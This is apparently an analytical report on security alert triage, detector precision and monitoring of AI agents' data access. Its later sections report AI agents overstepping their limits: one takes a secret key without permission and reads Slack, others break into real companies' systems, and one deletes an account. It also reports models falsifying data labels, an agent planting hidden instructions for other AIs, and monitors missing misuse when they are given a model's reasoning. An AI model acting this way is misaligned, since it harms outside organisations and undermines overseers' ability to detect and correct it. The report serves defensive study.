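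Five minutes is a reasonable guess for a check. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report that 90% of triage times at Sophos, a company that monitors other firms' networks, fell between one and 16 minutes. Some security operations centres receive far more alerts than people could read at that speed. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Those who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day came from large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. If the analysts split the alerts equally, each would get at least 5,000 a day and have less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour day. In practice, software first merges related alerts into fewer alarms, and analysts look mainly at those.

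An organisation can also act automatically on alerts that nobody has time to check. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates this with detectors that flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of innocent events, and analysts who recognise 90% of the true alerts they review. When the analysts have time to review only 12% of alerts, the organisation acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of innocent events. When they can review everything, it acts on only 0.7% of innocent events but also on fewer attacks (88.5%), because the analysts mistakenly dismiss some true alerts. The results follow from error rates that the researchers assumed, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it.

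### An experiment with two levels of false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether frequent false alarms also make people worse at judging the alarms they read. Its 52 volunteers, mainly computing students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, each played a junior analyst. They judged alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The screen showed the number of logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be in another country. A written guide explained how to weigh these clues.

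After the researchers excluded one volunteer who failed an attention check, 25 people judged 25 true and 25 false alarms. The other 26 judged seven true and 43 false ones, so 86% of their alarms were false. The researchers chose a false alarm rate of 50% for the first group because, citing Axelsson, they considered it the most an operator can tolerate. They did not tell either group how reliable the alarms were.

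Volunteers in the group with more false alarms had a median escalation precision of 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. They also took 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they escalated. The medians were 86% and 83%, but the means were 69% and 78%, and with only seven true alarms per person the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

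The rarity of true alarms alone explains most of the fall in precision. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alarms are true, but 39% when seven are true and 43 are false. The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%, on either side of that figure, and both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that false alarms impaired anyone's judgement. The slower work is better evidence that they affected people, although false alarms may take longer to judge, and the researchers had not yet compared the time spent on true and false alarms.

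The task lasted under an hour and used one kind of alarm, so it could not test whether analysts stop paying attention after months of false alarms, as Axelsson feared. It also had a much higher share of true alarms than many real queues. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of emails were harmless.

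Professional analysts have been studied less often. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from their own centre. The employees made correct decisions in 83% of cases but could seldom justify them correctly, so a supervisor who checks closed alerts by reading analysts' reasons may reject many correct decisions.

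### Correct alarms about harmless activity

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's estimate, given in an interview. After their survey, they interviewed 21 staff at seven security operations centres, and the analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Other estimates were much lower. For example, one survey respondent said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

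When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, the analysts described two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a threat that isn't there. One analyst monitored a furniture seller whose every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the tool correctly finds what it was built to find, but the organisation has a good reason for what it found. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of Java raises many alarms at companies that knowingly run old versions.

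Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This fits the findings of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, where 49% of alerts had a business reason at a centre from which they collected 115 million alerts over four years. Analysts need to know about the organisation to clear such alarms. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that it came from a security tool the company had installed without telling them. The networking team, who sat at the next desks, didn't know about it either. Another team was puzzled by a customer's silent network until they learned that the customer's staff did not work on Fridays.

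Interviewees at firms that monitor other companies said that analysts tend to pass doubtful alarms to the customer because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The customer then has to sort them. A second reviewer can fail to act on a true alarm that the first one correctly passed on. In 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target found the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' data. Target's analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

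The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and most of the centres were British and belonged to security firms. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Several interviewees trusted an alarm more when it combined several sources, and one said he found no single source useful on its own.

### A second test and the errors it shares

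The odds form of Bayes' rule supports that preference, because the likelihood ratios of two tests multiply if their errors are independent. This independence must hold separately among innocent reads and among misuse. Innocent reads that the first test flags must be no more likely than other innocent reads to be flagged by the second, and the same must be true of misuse.

In the insurer's original week, the detector raised nine true alerts and 100 false ones. Suppose the insurer adds a second test that checks whether the handler opened more files that evening than their caseload explains. This test flags 90% of misuse and 5% of innocent reads, a likelihood ratio of 18. The insurer sends an alert to the analyst only if both tests flag the read.

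| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Both tests, shared errors | 8.1 | 62 | 12% |

In the last row, 60 of the 100 false alerts come from handlers covering for absent colleagues. They open unfamiliar files, which sets off the first detector, and they open many of them, which sets off the second. The second detector therefore flags all 60, plus 5% of the other 40. Among reads the first detector has already flagged, the second detector's likelihood ratio is only about 1.5.

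A developer who measured the second test only on ordinary reads would miss this problem, because its false-positive rate there is still 5%. Requiring both tests also reduces the share of misuse that reaches the analyst from 90% to 81%, even when everything works as planned.

### Adding up evidence and waiting for more

An organisation can also combine weak signals about the same user or session over time. Suppose a poor detector checks each employee once a day and flags 20% of a thief's days and 5% of an honest person's. A day with an alert multiplies the odds that the employee is a thief by 4, and a day without one multiplies them by 0.84 (80% divided by 95%). If one of 1,000 employees is a thief, a single alert raises the probability that the flagged employee is the thief to only 0.4%.

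Over 20 days, a thief would typically have four alerts, which raise the probability of theft to about 1.6%. Over 60 days, a thief would typically have twelve alerts, which together raise it to about 81%, even though each is very weak evidence on its own. An honest employee would typically have three alerts in those 60 days and end up less suspect than at the start.

This works only if each alert's chance of being false is independent of the earlier alerts. An honest administrator whose job sets off the detector one day in five would build up the same record as the thief. Administrators produced 39% of false alarms in the ELICIT trial, so this would happen often. Comparing people with others who do the same job would help, since the insurer could then use the false-positive rate for that job.

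Accumulating evidence takes time, and in this example the thief steals for two months. Waiting can still be the cheapest choice. At the insurer, a wrongful suspension costs £5,000 and an unstopped leak costs £50,000. An alert with odds of 9 to 100 was slightly too weak to justify suspending a handler, because suspending at once costs about £4,600 on average and ignoring the alert costs about £4,100. The analyst could instead wait a day for a second signal, which appears for 80% of thieves and 5% of honest handlers, and suspend the handler only if it appears. If a thief can take £2,000 worth of data in that day, this policy costs about £1,200 on average. If a thief can take everything in a day, it costs about £4,400, so ignoring the alert is cheaper.

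In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) derived the best time to wait before acting on an alert. They treated the response as a series of decisions, each allowing for later signals. Because the resulting policy is often hard to apply, they also derived a simpler "myopic" one that does not plan as far ahead. In their simulations, the myopic policy did better than two common alternatives, a "Bayes policy" based on the updated probability of an intrusion and "m-strike" policies that act after a set number of signals.

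*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) suggests that holding back can be the better choice even with perfect detectors, because responding in the middle stages of an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Its model has only three system states and three possible responses, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

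### What automated triage removes and loses

Software can do part of the review by closing alerts before anyone reads them. The best evidence from daily use comes from AACT, the Sophos system, which learns from analysts' decisions. It relies mainly on how often analysts have investigated the same type of alert, at the same customer and at others, and closes alerts they would probably not investigate.

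Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos sent human analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, and calculated a false-negative rate of 1.36% from their decisions. Turcotte and colleagues don't fully explain what this is a percentage of. If it is a share of closed alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000. If it is a share of alerts worth investigating, and those made up 13% of all alerts, as they did in Sophos's training data, the number is nearer 6,000. Far fewer incidents were missed than either figure suggests, because in all but two cases the same incident also produced an alert that AACT handled correctly.

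Both of those incidents were missed because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. AACT copies analysts' judgement, including their errors. Its developers also carried out the evaluation themselves. AACT had plenty of examples to learn from, since analysts had investigated about 162,000 alerts in the original data. A company that confirms a handful of insider cases a year has far too few to train a similar system.

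Language models don't need that history, because they can search the logs and reason about each alert, but they can still miss many true alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company under attack. It tested five standard ways of organising an investigation by GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The best method missed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

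The models often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that the activity was innocent. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

The five approaches also made some of the same errors. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about nine. Combining the approaches would still have helped, because an analyst who read every alert that at least one of them escalated would have seen 199 of the 225 attack alerts, along with 143 false ones.

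Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one copy of the model investigates an alert and commits to a conclusion. A second copy challenges that conclusion without seeing the first copy's reasoning. A third decides whether to close the alert or escalate it, with stricter requirements for closing. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 US cents per alert.

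That result is less impressive because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the innocent ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught two more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody gave the models this shortcut, so the test does show that AIDA investigates better than the other approaches. But it is weak evidence about data-access alerts, where the same rule flags both guilty and innocent people.

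Attacks were also common in the test. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 innocent alerts, and it was about 83 times as likely to escalate an attack as an innocent alert. If its error rates stayed the same in the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where one alert in 10,000 was a successful attack, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be successful attacks.

Other results from 2026 vary widely. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents and wrongly kept 85 of 319 false ones, so it was only 3.6 times as likely to keep a real incident as a false one (its likelihood ratio). That is useful when more than half the alerts are real, as they were in that test, but if only one alert in 100 were real, under 4% of the alerts it kept would be real. In *CT0* (2026), a model saw only the alerts' wording and rough counts, and had to choose a quarter of the alert groups for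 analysts to review. It kept 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks. Choosing at random would have kept about 25%, and ranking the groups by count alone kept 42.4%.

Tests under working conditions are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 studies, only nine of which used real alerts from a security operations centre or a system in daily operation.

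### Microsoft's agent for DLP alerts

Microsoft sells an automated reviewer for Purview's DLP alerts, which Microsoft (2025) listed as generally available in December of that year. According to Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent*, the agent sorts alerts into "Needs Attention", "Less Urgent" and "Not Categorized". The sorting takes into account how sensitive the content is, whether someone shared it outside the organisation, and what the DLP rule was set to do. Administrators can add instructions in ordinary language, for example to give less weight to certain file types. Microsoft charges for the computing the agent uses, which depends on the number and type of alerts.

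These factors do not settle whether a transfer was authorised, so the agent would probably mark a medical report sent to an approved doctor "Needs Attention" unless the insurer had told it which doctors were approved. Analysts can correct the agent, and it applies the correction to later alerts about the same user and rule. This should remove many repeated benign triggers, but it could also help a thief if an analyst had cleared their first few transfers.

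The agent can also send a daily Teams message to the last person who changed a flagged file in SharePoint or OneDrive, asking them to remove the sensitive data. This is suitable when the data was put there by accident, but someone stealing the data would learn from the message that they had been noticed.

Microsoft advertises that the agent can "eliminate false positives", but its setup guide gives no precision or miss rate, and there is no known independent evaluation. A customer could check the agent as Sophos checks AACT, by having analysts review a random sample of the alerts it marks "Less Urgent". If they found no misuse in 300 alerts, the insurer could be 95% confident that misuse made up no more than about 1% of that group. This would show almost nothing about how well the agent sorts alerts on the insurer's medical emails, because only 0.75% of those alerts were misuse before sorting.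 To show that the agent had reduced the share below 0.1%, the analysts would have to check about 3,000 alerts and find no misuse.

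## Why detectors built for employees misjudge AI agents

A detector like ELICIT flags people who depart from their own habits or those of colleagues in the same job. An AI agent doing what its user asked departs from human habits in nearly every way such a detector measures. So the insurer's detector would raise many false alerts about agents, and it could miss misuse it would catch in a person.

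### What the usual inputs mean for an agent

A claims handler asks an agent to summarise last month's storm claims overnight. At 02:00 it opens 600 claims from across the department in ten minutes, most of them other handlers' cases. She normally reads 200 files a day, all in office hours. If the agent runs under her account, its activity is logged as hers. A detector that counted the unusual hour, volume, speed and range of files as four independent signs of theft would give her a very high score, even though all four resulted from one innocent request.

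*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses typical inputs for an employee detector, including how often each user normally logs in and downloads data, how regular their activity is, and how it compares with that of people in similar roles. The table shows how the meaning of such inputs changes for AI agents.

| Input | What a departure may mean for an employee | What it often means for an agent |
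|---|---|---|
| Identity | Someone else is using the account | The agent is running under its user's name |
| Working hours | Someone is avoiding colleagues | Someone scheduled the job for the night |
| Volume | Bulk copying | A large task |
| Breadth of files | Snooping or collecting | A search that opens many irrelevant files |
| Pace | A script is downloading files | The normal speed of the model and its tools |
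| Peer group | Work that the job does not explain | A different task or set of tools |
| History | A change in the person | A new model, prompt or tool |

A sudden change in an AI agent's pace may reflect the employer's switch to a different model rather than misuse. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes of 14 models doing research on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. A classifier could often identify the model from these records alone, and timing was the most useful clue.

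Regular timing can hide misuse. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* lowers a user's risk score when their activity follows a regular pattern, which makes sense for an employee who exports the same report every Friday. But scheduled agents nearly always follow a regular pattern. If instructions hidden in a file made an agent send customer records to a stranger at 02:00 every night, the regular timing would lower the agent's risk score.

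Peer comparison has a similar weakness. Copies of one agent share a model, a prompt and tools, so they are much more alike than two claims handlers, which makes a copy that behaves differently easier to notice. But a fault in the shared software affects every copy at once, so none of them stands out.

Mixing a person's activity with her agent's also makes the person harder to monitor. If the handler's profile updates automatically, after a month it will treat opening 600 claim files at 02:00 as normal for her. A thief with her password could then download 600 of them at that hour without raising an alert.

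### Telling the agent from its user

The insurer can keep separate profiles for the handler and her agent only if it can tell them apart in its log, which it can't do when the agent uses her password.

A key shared by the whole organisation is worse. Errico and colleagues point out that every action appears in the log under the same identity, so analysts can't tell which user an agent was working for. If 100 handlers' agents share a key and each reads 200 files a day, 600 extra reads by one agent increase the day's total by only 3%. If that agent had its own identity, the log would show that its reads had quadrupled.

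The better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and links it to the user. MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, does this mainly through OAuth, an older standard for delegating access. After the user signs in and approves certain actions, the service issues a token, which the software sends with each request instead of a password. A token can name both the user and the application. Since one application may run many agents, the log also needs an identifier for each run.

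Many MCP servers can't reliably log who made a request because they don't authenticate callers. MCP had no authentication until March 2025, and Errico and colleagues say it is still optional. They cite research that found over 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled.

Booth and colleagues are also considering SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems. Both could suit agents that exist for only a few minutes. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference abstract by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the proposal, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to it. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments but still has to write a draft project description. NIST is separately preparing security guidelines that treat single agents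 and groups of agents as different cases.

Giving an agent its own identity does not settle who is responsible for its actions. If the handler tells her agent to fetch a celebrity's medical report, the access log shows the agent's name even though the misuse is hers. She could also blame the agent for something she requested. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how to tie each action to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny.

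### What a useful record holds

For the storm summary, a record of one tool call might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What it tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Storm-summary agent, run 8812, with its model, prompt and tool versions | Which earlier runs make a fair comparison |
| User | The handler, who made the request at 18:00 | Who can explain the run |
| Task | "Summarise all open claims from last month's storm" | What the user authorised |
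| Tool call | Read claim 4417 at 02:03, successful | What the agent did |
| Data touched | A medical report labelled Confidential | How much harm a leak could do |
| Destination | The company's model service, then the handler's summary | Where the data went |

Errico and colleagues propose a minimum record that covers much of this. It includes the user, time and session, the original prompt, any available reasoning by the agent, the tool and its parameters, the server, the full response and the data sources. They do not list the model version, which an analyst needs to tell a misbehaving agent from an upgraded one.

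The destination is the hardest field in an agent's log to trust. In September 2025, someone altered an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, so that it secretly copied every email to an attacker. An agent's own log would have shown the same tool and intended recipient as before. Only a record made further along, such as the mail system's log, could show the extra address.

The agent's stated reasoning is also weak evidence, because hidden instructions that change what an agent does can change its explanation too. The user's original request is more reliable if the agent cannot edit it. Errico and colleagues suggest chaining the log entries by giving each one a code calculated from the entry before it, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain.

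A log that stores every tool response is itself a risk, because it becomes a second copy of all the medical reports the agents have read. Errico and colleagues recommend masking personal data in the log and recording only its type, its location and how the software detected it.

There is no settled standard for such records. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and research groups told NIST about agent security. Three of them, Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET, described standards for logging and observing agents as underdeveloped.

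### Baselines that change overnight

Even with a perfect record of what an agent did, a detector needs a baseline of normal behaviour to compare it with. An employee's habits change gradually, but an agent's normal behaviour can change from one run to the next, and in every copy at once.

Suppose the insurer's agents complete 500 runs a day, typically with 12 tool calls each, and the detector flags any run with more than 20. On an ordinary day it flags one innocent run, a false-positive rate of 0.2% per run. Then the model's provider releases a version that rereads each file to check its work, and a typical run takes 24 calls. The detector now flags most of the 500 runs, though misuse is no more common. A more efficient model would cause the detector to miss misuse instead. If a typical run needed only five calls, an agent could make 15 unauthorised ones without raising an alert.

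Models differ enough in how they work that their actions can identify them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave 24 models small coding tasks that tested whether a model checked its edits, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when a test contradicted the instructions. Their method identified the right model from its actions between 91% and 99% of the time. It needed separate reference data for each harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its calls. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. A baseline therefore describes a particular model in a particular harness, and changing either can make it useless.

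The change may come without warning, because providers can alter a model's weights, safety policies or serving software while its version and address stay the same (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case from an experiment on how evaluators influence self-adapting agents. The experiment used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, but the effect it measured averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce exact zeros.

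An agent's tools change too. Errico and colleagues say that almost all the applications that run MCP agents enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. An agent could gain a file-deletion tool overnight, and its first use of that tool would look abnormal even if the user had asked for the deletion.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version. The organisation would replace the old baseline with one built from fresh test runs, and let the agent resume only after it passed. This prevents misleading comparisons, but it halts work at every update and misses unannounced ones. To detect unannounced updates, the insurer could repeat a few fixed tasks every night, much as Wang and colleagues suggest for checking which model a service actually uses. Their method had a balanced accuracy of only about 80% when the test included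 unfamiliar models. If its errors were evenly split, about one nightly check in five would wrongly report that a familiar model had changed.

Many agents also exist for only one run, so they have no history to compare it with. The insurer can instead compare the run with earlier runs of the same task, whichever agent performed them. *TraceAegis* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It learns the stable steps in one kind of work, such as a clinic's triage, and checks whether a new run meets the conditions for those steps.

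Task baselines also help with long-lived agents. An agent might usually read three files to answer a customer's question, but audit 3,000 files once a month. A baseline for customer questions would flag a question that led to 300 reads, while a baseline for the whole agent would not, because it would have to accept 3,000 reads as normal. But task baselines need enough runs of each task, and the monthly audit provides only twelve a year. They would also miss a payroll agent that suddenly began answering customers' questions in the normal way. A baseline for that agent's identity would catch this, so an organisation with long-lived agents has reason to keep both kinds of baseline.

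### Twenty times the accesses

Agents also produce many more events than employees do. Suppose the insurer's staff make 500,000 file accesses a day and its detector has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per access. The detector raises 50 false alarms a day. If agents increase the accesses to 10 million, the same rate produces 1,000 false alarms a day. To keep the total at 50, the insurer would need a rate of 1 in 200,000.

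A higher volume of accesses does not by itself make each alert less trustworthy. If 1 access in 100,000 is misuse, and the detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags about 0.01% of legitimate accesses, then about 8% of its alerts are correct, however many accesses it monitors.

| | Employees | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses per day | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Misuses per day | 5 | 100 |
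| True alerts per day | 4.5 | 90 |
| False alerts per day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Hours to check them all, at 12 an hour | 4.5 | 91 |

An analyst with six hours a day can check all the alerts in the first column, so the insurer catches 90% of misuse. He can check only 72 of the 1,090 alerts in the second column. If he picked them at random, they would include about six of the day's 100 cases of misuse. He would find slightly more misuse than in the first column, but the share that goes uncaught would rise from 10% to 94%.

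Precision falls if agents make more accesses for the same amount of misuse. An agent may open 20 files to answer a question that a handler would answer from one. If misuses stayed at five a day while accesses rose to 10 million, the base rate would fall to 1 in 2 million and precision to about 0.4%.

Judging whole runs would make the target easier to reach. If the 10 million accesses belonged to 50,000 runs of 200 each, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per run would produce 50 false alarms a day. Each check would probably take longer, though, because the analyst would have to understand 200 accesses.

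### Comparing actions with the stated task

Analysts have one large advantage when monitoring agents: an agent usually starts from a written request, which the log can keep. An employee's current task is often not written down. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that separating misuse from unusual but legitimate work requires knowing that task, along with the person's role, the data and the wider context.

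The insurer can use the request to work out what data the task needs. The storm summary needs open claims from last month with a storm code and the policies they refer to, and it should go only to the handler. The insurer then checks each tool call against that description. Of 600 reads in a run, 580 might be claims on the list, 15 the related policies, and five medical histories. The analyst can review those five alongside the request. Hospital auditors similarly check record access against appointments, but they have to infer why someone opened a record.

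Comparing an agent's actions with a description of its task also produces errors. An agent often has to open a file to find out whether it is relevant, so comparison with a strict description would flag innocent searching. If a language model writes the description, the description may misstate the request. The failure is worse when the request is itself misuse. If a handler asks for her neighbour's medical report, the agent's actions match the task perfectly and the comparison raises no alert.

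Employers can also monitor agents more closely than staff, because privacy limits them less. An agent has no private correspondence or sick leave to protect, so an employer can record its whole run and let an analyst replay it. Some limits remain, because an employee wrote the request to the agent and the files it uses contain customers' data.

### Tests on agent logs

Detectors work much better when they can read the content of an agent's tool calls and the responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 innocent agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what went into a tool, what came out, or both. A detector that used only metadata, such as tool names and the length of responses, had an ROC area of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the text of the calls and responses, the area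 rose to 0.917. The attacks mostly changed the content of the calls and left their structure alone, so the metadata looked much the same with or without an attack.

A simpler method based on decision trees did even better, with an area under the curve of 0.975. It flagged 93% of attacked sessions and 7% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 13. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, about 1.3% of the method's alerts would be true. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, false-positive rates ranged from 21% to 31% per session.

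Zavrak also found that familiar tasks inflated the results. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the area under the curve for metadata rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because a detector could learn which tools went with which tasks. An insurer that tested its detector only on familiar tasks would therefore overestimate how well it would work when staff gave their agents new ones. Even the better results may be inflated, because all the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model, while the innocent sessions came from eight. Zavrak accepts that the detectors may partly have recognised that model's style.

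A detector can also learn to treat ordinary agent work as an attack. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) describes a language model trained on security examples, about 90% of them focused on attacks, and tested on 15 malicious and 15 innocent workflows. The model labelled nine of the malicious workflows and ten of the innocent ones "malicious", and the rest "suspicious", so an organisation that treated both labels as alerts would have received an alert for every workflow. One innocent workflow, which the model labelled data exfiltration, queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Thirty workflows is a small sample, but because the model cleared none of the 15 innocent ones, it is unlikely to clear more than about one in five innocent workflows.

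Some published scores look much better. Zavrak cites an F1 score above 0.94 for *TraceAegis*, though its method needs labelled templates for each scenario. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of innocent runs would score 0.94 if half the runs were attacks. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would score about 0.03.

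## How often AI agents misuse data

The rate of one attacked run in 1,000 used in that calculation was an assumption, like the other base rates used for agents so far. In 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute published measurements that could replace some of these assumptions. The measured rates range from about four runs in 100,000 to more than four in five, mainly because the researchers counted different kinds of misuse under very different conditions.

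### Five causes

An agent may misuse data because it is overeager, misunderstands the situation, is redirected by hidden instructions, pursues a goal of its own, or has a user who is stealing data. Each cause needs its own misuse rate, since a safeguard that works against one may not affect the others. For example, asking the user to confirm every risky step restrains an overeager agent but not a dishonest user.

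OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a clear case of overeager action in a simulation of coding work by OpenAI staff. A user asked the agent to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The agent took a secret key from a running service's settings without the user's permission and used it to read Slack messages as that service. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to this kind of eagerness, together with a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

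The best example of a mistake involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. During a security exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's chat application, but it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it treated the real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and asked the model whether it had authorisation. It said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The mistake was therefore partly a failure to check, which makes it hard to separate from overeagerness.

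The available figures for prompt injection measure how often attacks succeed, not how often they occur. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on OpenAI's models, some aimed at stealing data. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To calculate a base rate, the insurer would also need to know what share of its agents' runs encounter an attack. If one run in 10,000 did, and 1% of those attacks succeeded, the base rate would be one in a million. Neither company's incident reports describe data stolen from a user in this way. The closest case is in *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where an agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

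These reports document no case of a model taking data to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic looked for one in its incidents and found no evidence of one. OpenAI's monitoring software reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it assigned that level to none of 54,218 simulated coding tasks. By the rule of three used for audits, the true rate of such flags is probably below 1 in 18,000, but this is weak evidence about plans that the monitor would fail to recognise. A possible exception involves falsifying data rather than taking it. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol entered false labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000.

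The reviews contain no example of a person using an agent to steal, and were unlikely to, because the testers wrote the requests themselves. The rate of this kind of misuse depends on how many users are dishonest and how often the agent refuses them. An insurer would therefore have to start from its estimate of insider misuse, which is uncertain.

### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own security tests for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model gained access to a real organisation's systems, a rate of about 4 per 100,000 runs.

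The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the similar name. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
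- In one run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an error by Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the text.

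The first review missed a fourth incident. It had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts (the full records of what models wrote and did), and the agent overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. In one run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it going, and it tried seven more times to stop. Meanwhile, it entered another organisation's system and read one person's personal information.

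The total is therefore seven runs in four incidents. Dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong, because the first search did not include the group of runs in which the January case was found.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of agents working for other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second stage, a Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

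Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the rate in the first review. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because the models had become safer. In many of the added transcripts, the model had little chance of reaching an outsider's data. Both rates are correct, but they cover different sets of transcripts.

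The wider scan also gives only limited assurance that nothing else happened. It found all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as about 47%, even if the four are representative of all incidents. They may not be, since Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan. Another Claude model's written reasoning can also make a Claude reviewer less likely to flag misuse. When Anthropic tested one of its other monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when given the model's reasoning, which described the targets as simulated, and about 50% without it.

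### From break-in exercises to office work

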